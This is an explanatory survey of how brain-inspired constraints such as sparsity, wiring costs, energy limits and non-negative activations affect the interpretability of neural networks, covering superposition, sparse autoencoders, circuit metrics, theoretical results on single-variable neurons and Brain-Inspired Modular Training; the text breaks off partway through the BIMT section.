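# Brain-like constraints on neural networks as a way to make them easier to interpret

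## What brain-like constraints are and what counts as interpretable

Brain-like constraints are limits that researchers add to an artificial neural network's design or training because they resemble limits on biological brains. Connections in a brain take up space and energy, most neurons are quiet most of the time, and neighbouring cells tend to do similar work. An ordinary artificial network has none of these limits, so every unit can connect to every unit in the next layer, at any strength, and all of them can be active at once. Researchers hope that adding such constraints will make a network easier for people to understand, or make it behave more like a human. Evidence for one of these effects may not be evidence for the other.

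### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units, which many authors call neurons. Each unit produces a number, called its activation, by multiplying each incoming activation by a weight, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units form layers, and training adjusts the weights between layers in small steps to lower an error score called the loss. Because the weights aren't written by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given unit will respond to. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero.

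Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP, a block of ordinary units that handles each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

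$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have made their addition. Because everything adds, the output of any component can influence any later one, including components many layers further on, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band that holds millions of nearly interference-free channels.

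In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its average error is called the pretraining loss, and researchers use it as a rough measure of capability, where lower is better. A fair test of a constraint compares models with the same pretraining loss, because a weak model can look simple merely by doing little.

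### Superposition

A monosemantic unit responds to one human-recognisable concept, which makes it convenient to interpret. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice".

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. (A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network keeps track of.) The smallest example has two features and one unit. Suppose the unit's value, h, is +1 when the text is about poetry and −1 when it is about dice. A later layer can recover poetry as ReLU(h) and dice as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exactly right if only one topic is present, but if both are present, they cancel to zero and the network loses both. Texts about both are rare,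 so the occasional mistake does little harm, and one unit can store two features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They gave a network five features of differing importance but only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the two most important each got a dimension and the network dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in opposite pairs like the one above. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

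Their analysis explains why rarity matters. For a purely linear network, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is the direction that stores it. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out. The second is interference, the cost of storing features in directions that overlap. In a linear network the interference always outweighs the gain from squeezing in an extra feature, so superposition never pays. ReLU changes this, because it clips negative interference to zero, and that interference is then free as long as only one feature is present at a time. The rarer the features, the more often that condition holds.

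The poetry-and-dice trick needs a negative activation, and a biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Yet banning negative activations is not enough to stop superposition. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues put ReLU on the storing units and trained 40 of them to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were usually present, every unit served a single feature, but when each feature appeared only one time in a thousand, every unit was highly polysemantic.

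This makes a network harder to understand from its weights. A weight between a "dog" unit and a "fur" unit is easy to interpret, but a weight between a poetry-and-dice unit and another mixed unit could serve any of the pairings, or could be a side effect that other units cancel later. Mixed units also make it impossible to list a model's features by going through its units, and without such a list nobody can show that a model lacks some worrying mechanism.

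It is less certain how much of this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for every feature. A constraint could therefore remove superposition entirely and still leave some units with several meanings.

### From biological limits to training rules

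According to *Less is more*, the human brain runs on about 20 watts and has about 100 billion neurons, with about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them, or one in every hundred million possible pairs. The paper adds that most connections are short and that the wiring is sparse overall but relatively dense within modules, which are groups of cells that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Evolution appears to have kept wiring very close to the minimum in at least one animal. *Network architectures supporting learnability* cites a finding that the layout of nerve clusters in a nematode worm needs the least total wire of 40 million alternatives. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* notes that the wiring of artificial networks has no geometry or cost, so researchers have to add both.

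| Limit on brains | Artificial version | What changes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Few connections | Weight sparsity | Training holds most weights at exactly zero |
| Long connections cost space and energy | Wiring cost | Each unit gets a position in an imagined space, and the loss includes a charge that grows with a connection's length and strength |
| Firing costs energy | Activity penalty | The loss includes a charge for total activity |
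| Firing rates cannot be negative | Non-negative activations | A function such as ReLU, or a penalty, keeps activations at zero or above |
| Most neurons are quiet at any moment | Activation sparsity | Only a few units stay active on each input, and the rest go to zero |
| Neighbouring cells do similar work | Topography | Units sit on a grid, and the loss falls when neighbours respond alike |

Most of these constraints are penalties. The network minimises its ordinary loss plus λ times some cost, and the researcher chooses a λ large enough to have an effect but small enough that the network still does its job well. The alternative is a hard limit, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step.

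These constraints resemble biology only loosely. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that in brain-inspired modular training, a well-known method with a wiring cost, the positions of the units are arbitrary, whereas neurons have physical positions. The table also simplifies the biology. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* notes that nobody has confirmed the sparse-coding hypothesis for the cerebral cortex, although sparse coding would save energy. Nor do brains simply minimise energy use. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* gives the example of the squid's giant axon, which uses orders of magnitude more energy per signal than a typical mammalian brain cell because the squid needs the speed. "Brain-like" therefore describes an idea's origin and is not a reason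 to expect the idea to work.

### Constraining a model or analysing a finished one

Adding a constraint during training is one response to superposition. The more common response is to train a dense model for performance alone and decode it afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes the finished model's activations $h$, turns them into a much longer list $z$ in which only a few entries are nonzero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. In its standard form it minimises

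$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $D$ is the rebuilding step and the second term is a charge on the total size of the entries. Researchers then look at which inputs trigger each entry and try to name it. The idea has the same ancestry as several of the constraints above: sparse coding began as a theory of how brains represent information. The difference is that the autoencoder imposes sparsity on a description of the model and leaves the model alone.

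That is its main advantage, because the original model loses no performance. The main drawback is that the description can be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activations with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one.

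A constrained model avoids the problem of a faulty translation because people inspect the same units that do the computing. But someone has to train the model under the constraint, and it will probably perform worse. Elhage and colleagues found that a penalty on activity easily eliminated superposition in their toy networks but raised the loss, and they expected a large drop in performance in real language models. According to Sharkey and colleagues, by early 2025 many attempts to train for readable activations had produced uncompetitive models and had failed to keep superposition out. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of Gao and colleagues' work, presents constrained training as a complement to the analysis of dense models.

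Newer evidence suggests that dense models may be less opaque than either camp assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 of its MLP units accounted for the behaviour almost completely, making the explanation as compact as one built from autoencoder features. Ordinary units did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, where the activity of many units has already mixed together, instead of the units themselves. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models with brain-like constraints should therefore be compared with dense models examined using current tools, not just the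 tools of 2022.

### Three things that success can mean

The claim that a constraint made a network "more interpretable" or "more brain-like" can mean that the network has smaller circuits, that its units match single concepts, or that it resembles humans more closely. Researchers measure each of these properties differently.

**Smaller circuits.** A circuit is the part of a network that is said to carry out one behaviour. It consists of nodes, such as units or attention heads, and the edges between them. To find out which parts a behaviour depends on, researchers replace a node's activation with a fixed value, which is called ablation, and check whether the behaviour is disrupted. The value may be zero, but many researchers prefer the node's average activation because zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

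Arora and colleagues' experiment shows how the scoring works. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the size of that preference is the score $m$. The researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit $C$ and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, and here a good circuit leaves a value near zero. The first test shows whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and the second whether it is necessary. Few circuits do well on everything: Barez and colleagues put the usual share of behaviour that a circuit explains at 60–80%.

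Researchers studying a constrained model usually measure how small a circuit can get while still doing its task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the error below a set target, then counted the remaining edges. Their main measure is the geometric mean of those counts. Such measures are comparable across studies only if a node means the same thing in each. A node in their work is a single unit or channel, while in other studies it is a whole attention head, so a circuit of ten heads may contain far more parts than a circuit of a hundred units. Gao and colleagues also concede that size is only a proxy for whether a person can understand the circuit.

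**Units that match single concepts.** The simplest check is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and see what they have in common. This tends to overstate how well the unit matches one concept, because the strongest activations often share a theme that the weaker ones lack. A stricter test is to write a short explanation of the unit and measure how well it predicts the unit's activation on varied text. When GPT-4 did this for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, its explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of them (about 1.7%). That figure depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons as well as on the neurons themselves, so it is better for comparing two networks than for judging one. Predicting a unit's activation also doesn't show what the unit does in the model, which can be tested by changing the activation. If a unit stands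 for "blue", raising or lowering its activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

**Resemblance to humans.** Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people (or animals) and compare the results. They may check whether pictures that produce similar activity in a brain also produce similar activity in the network, or how well the network's activations predict brain recordings for pictures not used in the fitting. For behaviour, they compare choices and mistakes. Image models rely more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide where a person would use its shape. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found similarity scores fragile when used to compare one model with another, and comparisons with noisy brain recordings are probably no more robust.

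Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others. Gao and colleagues' circuits are small, but for the harder tasks a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also do other jobs. Conversely, they note that earlier circuits built from autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, even though people can often name the individual features. A mechanism can also be understandable without resembling how people solve the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which researchers worked out how a small transformer performed modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that it used Fourier transforms.

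The brain is a problem for this approach because it obeys every limit in the table, yet neuroscientists have found many polysemantic neurons in it. Seet and colleagues, who favour building networks with more local connections, accept that nobody would call a brain interpretable in the sense that applies to artificial models. They attribute this less to the brain's local wiring than to what single neurons compute, which fits poorly with the functions that human mathematics uses. If they are right, an artificial network with simple units and brain-like wiring could be easier to understand than a brain.

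## Why limits on energy and firing could make single neurons readable

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to assign one concept to one unit. Suppose a layer's activations are $h$ and the next step reads them through a weight matrix $U$. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $R$, so that each unit carries a blend of the old ones, and multiply the weights by its inverse:

$$U h = (U R^{-1})(R h)$$

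If one version of a layer has a unit for size and a unit for colour, infinitely many other versions have two units that each respond to both. These versions all produce the same output, so they have the same loss. This is a different problem from superposition, because it arises even when the network has enough units to give every feature its own.

Biology suggests two constraints that could select among solutions that perform the task equally well: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, argued that together these constraints push each neuron towards representing a single variable. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extended the argument to classifiers that get information about the world only through a complicated input, such as an image. Their theorems separate what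 the task alone determines from what the constraints add.

### What the task alone determines

Zhou and Klindt assume that a list of hidden quantities, called latent variables, lies behind every input: $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$. For a handwritten digit, one of them might be the slant of the strokes. A fixed function $g$ turns the latents into the input, $x = g(z)$. It can be very tangled, provided that it is continuous and invertible, so that the input preserves everything about the latents. The network then turns the input into $m$ activations, $h(z)$. The true probability of each label and the network's estimate of it are

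$$p(y\mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z), \qquad q(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(U h(z))$$

where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities. $W^*$ is a fact about the world, while $h$ and $U$ are what the network learns. One more number matters: $n'$, the rank of $W^*$ (after centring), counts the independent directions among the latents that affect the label. The theorems assume that training finds the best possible solution.

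If there are at least as many neurons as relevant directions ($m \ge n'$), every optimal network satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*$$

where $\nu(z)$ is a leftover part that the readout cannot detect. The proof is short. With enough neurons, some network can match the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network must. Take the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities, and the normalising part of the softmax cancels:

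$$(u_y - u_{y'})\cdot h(z) = (w^*_y - w^*_{y'})\cdot z$$

Here $u_y$ and $w^*_y$ are the rows of $U$ and $W^*$ for label $y$. The right-hand side is linear in the latents, so whatever the readout detects in $h$ must be linear in them too. The network has undone $g$, however complicated it was, but only up to the unknown mixture $A$.

Much of this follows from the assumption that label scores are linear in the latents. The theorem also applies only to the layer that feeds into the softmax. In a transformer, that layer is the end of the residual stream, whose entries can be negative. The theorem does not constrain the middle layers.

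With fewer neurons than relevant directions ($m < n'$), even linear recovery generally fails. A linear code then maps some direction among the latents to zero, and the network has to give every label the same probability along that direction. Zhou and Klindt show that such a code could be optimal only if the readout gave all labels equal probability everywhere, which other codes can easily improve on. (The proof assumes that the latents have positive density throughout a region of space and that the direction mapped to zero passes through it.) In simulations with eight relevant directions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one with two, four and six neurons. With eight and ten neurons, both matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

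### One latent variable per neuron

The limits on firing and energy come in at this point. Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron carries exactly one latent variable, multiplied by a positive constant, if all of the following hold in addition to the assumptions above:

- The label comes first and the latents follow from it, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it.
- Given the label, the latents are independent and non-negative, and each has an exponential distribution (small values are common and large ones rare) whose rate depends on the label.
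- All labels are equally common, and the product of the rates is the same for every label.
- Every latent affects the label, which requires more labels than latents.
- Neurons, latents and relevant directions are equal in number: $m = n = n'$.
- Activations cannot be negative.
- The variance of the activations within a class, added up over all neurons and averaged over classes, has a fixed value $C$.
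- Among networks that classify equally well, training picks the one with the lowest energy, meaning the lowest expected squared activity $\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2$.

The fixed variance stops the network from cheating. Without it, the network could halve every activation, double the readout weights and save energy indefinitely.

Since there are no spare neurons, the leftover part $\nu(z)$ disappears and $h(z) = Az$. No entry of $A$ can be negative, because a neuron with a negative weight would go below zero whenever that latent was large and the others were near zero. The energy then works out as

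$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = 2C + 2\sum_j \sum_{i<k} A_{ji}A_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[r_i r_k]$$

where $r_i$ is the average of latent $i$ within a class. The double sum is a charge for mixing. It is zero only if each neuron has a single nonzero weight, and because $A$ is invertible, no two neurons can pick the same latent.

An example with two latents and two neurons shows the size of the energy penalty. The latents are independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron's expected squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. In all three codes below, each neuron has variance 1 and a linear readout can recover both latents.

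| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mean of each neuron | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | 1 | 4 |
| Non-negative mixture | $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ | $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$ | 1.4 | 5.92 |
| Signed mixture | $0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$ | $0.8z_2 - 0.6z_1$ | 0.2 | 2.08 |

The non-negative mixture uses 48% more energy than separate neurons because the latents' averages add up, so each neuron's energy use is $1 + 1.4^2 = 2.96$. The signed mixture uses the least energy, since subtracting one latent from the other cancels most of the average. But its neurons sometimes go negative, which the rule against negative firing doesn't allow. In this example, the energy limit alone would therefore favour mixing, and both limits are needed to favour separate neurons.

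Zhou and Klindt's simulations had five latents and 100 classes. With ReLU outputs, the neurons lined up with the latents, but slowly. Only three of ten runs reached an average correlation of 0.9 between neurons and their matching latents within a million updates. All ten did when weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, was set to 0.03.

Further runs with weight decay raise doubt about how much the brain-like part contributes. Replacing ReLU with an output that could go negative only lowered the correlation from 0.994 to 0.968, while changing the data so that the latents had random signs lowered it to 0.049. Zhou and Klindt caution that such runs show what one training procedure finds and don't establish which assumptions are necessary. Still, non-negative latents seem to have mattered more in practice than non-negative neurons.

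The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the network has as many neurons as there are latent variables. Nobody knows how many latent variables underlie English text, or whether a true list of them exists, so nobody can set a model's width to match. If superposition is common in language models, they have far fewer neurons than features.

### Recovering variables from too few neurons

Another of Zhou and Klindt's theorems covers networks with fewer neurons than latents. It assumes that the latents determine the label, as when a person labels a photograph. The label depends on the latents only through a compressed summary $A^*z$ with $n'$ entries, where $n'$ can be much smaller than $n$. The network needs at least $n'$ neurons.

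Two further assumptions make recovery possible. At most $k$ latents are nonzero at once, and $A^*$ never maps a nonzero vector with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two different sets of latents with at most $k$ nonzero entries each differ in at most $2k$ places, so their summaries always differ. By the theorem, the trained network loses exactly the same directions as $A^*$. Anyone who knows the network's mixture $A$ can therefore find the only $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries that fits the activations.

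In practice, researchers don't know $A$ and have to estimate it, which is roughly what a sparse autoencoder does. Zhou and Klindt compressed 16 latents into eight neurons and recovered them almost perfectly when they supplied $A$. When an algorithm had to learn $A$ from activations alone, the average correlation between recovered and true latents was about 0.86 with one latent active at a time, and markedly lower with two or three. The individual neurons still mix latents in every case. Sparsity in the world makes recovery possible without any brain-like limit on the network, so this theorem supports decoding a finished model more than constraining one.

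### Spare neurons and missing combinations

Whittington and colleagues reached the one-variable-per-neuron result with a slightly different argument. Their variables can be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its firing from dropping below zero. If two independent variables each range from −1 to 1, a neuron that carries one of them with weight 1 needs a baseline of 1. A neuron that mixes them with weights 0.8 and −0.6 needs a baseline of 1.4, because both terms can reach their minimum at the same time. The total squared baseline is 3.92 for two such mixed neurons and 2 for two pure ones, and the difference of 1.92 is the same as in the exponential example.

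Their simulations supported the idea beyond the simple linear case. Small networks with six hidden factors devoted separate neurons to each factor when all the constraints applied, and mixed factors within neurons when any constraint was removed. Sparsity penalties did not have this effect, so sparse firing alone doesn't seem to separate the factors. They also trained a network to track its own location and nearby objects. With ReLU, it developed a separate group of cells for each, resembling the grid cells (which fire at regularly spaced locations) and object-vector cells found in rodents. Without ReLU, all the cells looked alike and none was easy to describe.

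The original version of their second theorem was wrong, however, and the correction shows how fragile the result is. The theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the factors. As first published, it did not require the neurons to be linear functions of the factors. The corrected paper gives a counterexample with two factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons:

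$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(v),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-v), \qquad u=\tfrac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2},\; v=\tfrac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $u$, and a similar subtraction gives $v$, so a linear readout recovers both factors exactly. No neuron needs a baseline, and the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code. No non-negative code with readout weights of the same size can use less. Yet every neuron depends on both factors. Encoding $e_1$ and $e_2$ directly in the same way also takes 2/3, so spare neurons and a nonlinearity, which nearly every real network has, are enough to make the two arrangements tie on energy again.

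Whittington and colleagues also assumed that the variables were statistically independent, which is rarely true of real data. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption is stronger than necessary. The most important factor is whether the variables can take their extreme values together. Suppose two uncorrelated variables range from −1 to 1, and either one neuron encodes their sum or two neurons encode one variable each. The two separate neurons each need a baseline of 1, which uses $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ units of energy. If both variables can be −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which uses 4 units, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the data never contain that combination and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2, which uses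 1.44 units, so mixing is more efficient.

For a network that encodes the variables linearly and reconstructs them perfectly, Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. With variables $s_j$ shifted to have mean zero (and signs chosen so that the minimum is no further from zero than the maximum), every neuron in the optimal code carries at most one variable if and only if, for every set of weights $w$,

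$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot s^{[i]}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the data points and $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is an average over them. The first term is the baseline of a mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the cost of separate baselines. In one dataset, removing a single extreme point turned the optimal code from separate to mixed.

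Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern less sharply. One had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Its units represented the two variables separately when both varied freely, but mixed them as the researchers removed corner combinations from the data. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing. The sensitivity to single data points comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. A network that can give up a little accuracy to save energy ignores very rare combinations.

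The same limits on energy and firing can produce readable neurons on one dataset and mixed neurons on another. Many combinations of properties never occur in natural images or text, so even a network that obeyed both limits perfectly would probably have some mixed neurons.

### Mixed neurons in real brains

Neuroscientists call polysemantic neurons mixed-selective, and they are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) describes responses there as very diverse and often dependent on complex nonlinear combinations of task variables.

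Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued in 2013 that this mixing is useful. For example, an animal may need to respond only when exactly one of two cues, $a$ and $b$, is present, where each is 0 or 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ gets all four cases right. Adding a neuron $c$ that fires only when both cues are present solves the problem, because $a + b - 2c$ is 1 when exactly one cue is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron with a linear mixture such as $0.8a + 0.6b$ would not help, because a readout can already compute that sum from neurons that encode $a$ and $b$ separately. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, nonlinear mixing raises the dimensionality of the population's activity, and the number of distinctions that a simple readout can make grows exponentially with dimensionality.

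The energy theorems leave out this benefit because they assume the network only has to compute linear functions of the latent variables. Most of the computation in a deep network is nonlinear. When Whittington and colleagues gave a deep network inputs that required nonlinear processing, its early layers still mixed the factors, and only the later layers separated them. If language models behave similarly, energy limits would improve readability least in the middle layers, where much of the interesting computation takes place.

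Neurons in brains also differ in how much they mix variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports recordings from monkeys that compared numbers, in which some prefrontal neurons responded only to number or only to the decision and others to combinations. In one experiment, grid cells kept a purely spatial code when researchers added rewards, while in another their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues attribute this difference to the range of combinations of position and reward. Every combination was possible in the first experiment, but in the second the rewards stayed in fixed places for the day. Their simulated network kept separate cells for position and reward unless every room it was trained on had fixed rewards.

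Dorrell and colleagues also suggest that some mixed selectivity is an illusion. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed a single object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have found neurons that seemed to respond to both but were actually tracking the third. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model, because nobody has a full list of its variables. But Dorrell and colleagues accept that many brain cells really do respond to more than one variable.

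### Which features, or only where they sit

Zhou and Klindt's theorems are also relevant to whether constraints make a network more human-like. In their theory, the task and the data determine which features a network represents. The energy limit affects only how those features are spread across units, because it selects among networks that already classify equally well. The simulations were consistent with this. Networks with and without ReLU both recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear mixture, but they differed in whether single neurons matched single latents.

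If this holds more widely, two networks trained on similar data should learn similar features whether or not they share any constraint, and so should a network and a brain exposed to the same world. Brain-like constraints might then make human-like features easier to find without making them more human-like.

An obvious objection is that networks and brains often score as only moderately similar. But the usual scores depend on layout as well as content. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that hold the same $n$ features in $m$ units each, with activations $A_a z$ and $A_b z$. They proved that, for uncorrelated features and plenty of data, two standard measures (representational similarity analysis and linear centred kernel alignment) both approach

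$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^{\mathsf T}A$$

$G$ measures how much each pair of features overlaps in the units, so it describes only the layout. If the two layouts are random and unrelated, the score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two networks with the same 1,000 features in 100 units each would then score only about 0.1. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could outscore pairs that shared all of them, simply because the pairs with identical features were more compressed. Predicting one network's activations from the other's by linear regression has the same weakness.

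Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different layouts for the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of such toy networks in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. The pairs shared many features, but almost no unit had a close match in the other network. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of raw units sharply raised the similarity score for networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with eight, which shared fewer features. Scores for the image models ResNet50 and ViT also mostly rose, except at an intermediate layer of ResNet50. The features predicted activity in the human visual cortex better than the raw units did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT.

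These gains are consistent with hidden similarity but do not prove it. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may build new features as well as separate old ones, and that nobody is sure whether brains use superposition. Liu and colleagues studied two other image models, DINO and CLIP. At most layers, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's raw activations better than the first model's raw units did. But they had trained the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. David Klindt co-wrote all three papers, so they are not fully independent.

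Some evidence suggests that layout is partly shared as well. Liu and colleagues note that certain kinds of tuning, such as face selectivity, recur across individuals and species, which would be unlikely if every brain arranged its features at random. Zhou and Klindt compared four image models and found that units that were easier to interpret tended to have closer matches in other models. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. In two macaques, the correlations were positive but small (0.16 and 0.14) and not statistically significant. Shared limits such as non-negative firing could explain common layouts, but so could shared data, because the structure of the data helps determine which neurons separate.

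Strong enough constraints can also change what a network represents. In the theorems, the energy limit acts only after the network has done its task perfectly, whereas a real penalty competes with the task throughout training. The activity penalty in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks removed superposition but raised the loss, and a network that can no longer share units between features may have to drop the rarer ones. To find out which effect a constraint has, researchers would need to train the same architecture on the same data with and without it, then compare the two networks' recovered features as well as their raw units.

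## Penalising long connections

Units in an ordinary network have no location. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. A drawing of the connections therefore usually looks tangled, even if the network has separate parts. Penalising long connections favours arrangements in which units that work together are side by side, where a person might see them as a group.

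The idea of penalising long connections is older than modern deep learning. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, simulated networks that favoured short connections and found that they tended to split tasks into subtasks. In 2001, John Bullinaria's simulations cast doubt on how general such results were. Modules evolved when networks learned with one error measure, but a different measure produced better networks without modules.

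Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution to test the idea on tiny networks with eight input pixels and at most 14 hidden units. The networks had to report whether both halves of the image contained an object. Selection favoured good performance in every run, and in some runs it also penalised the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. This score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The left and right pixels fed separate modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty, and in none of the others. The modular networks also performed slightly better, and needed a median of 3 generations instead of 65 to adapt when the task changed from "both halves" to "either half".

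They also found that the wiring penalty raised modularity even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together, so modules in a network's wiring do not prove that the problem has separate parts. Penalising the number of connections, whatever their length, worked about as well as penalising length. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, also produced modules without taking distance into account. His networks had to identify a pattern and say where it was. With all connections allowed, evolution favoured hidden units that served both tasks, but when he allowed half of the connections or fewer, almost every hidden unit served only one. Limiting the number of connections may therefore matter more than limiting their length.

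### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought wiring costs to networks that learn by gradient descent, the usual method of improving weights in small steps. They called their method Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT). It gives every unit a position in a plane. The units of each layer sit in a row, evenly spaced across a width $A$, and neighbouring rows are a distance $y$ apart. The length of the connection between unit $j$ in one row and unit $k$ in the next is

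$$d_{jk} = |x_j - x_k| + y$$

and the network minimises

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}| + y\sum |b_k|\Big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, the $w_{jk}$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant that unit $k$ adds to its input. With $A = 0$ all connections have the same length, and the charge becomes the standard L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 penalty pulls small weights towards zero as hard as large ones, so weights that contribute little to the prediction end up at or near zero. In BIMT the pull also grows with length, so a long connection has to be more useful than a short one to survive.

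The L1 term also discourages blending units, which ordinary training does not penalise. For example, replacing one weight of 1 with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 raises the penalty from 1 to 1.4.

Gradient descent cannot easily move a useful unit to a better place, so BIMT also swaps units. Every 200 training steps, it ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It then takes each of the top few in turn, tries swapping it with every other unit in the layer, and keeps the swap that reduces the wiring cost most, if any does.

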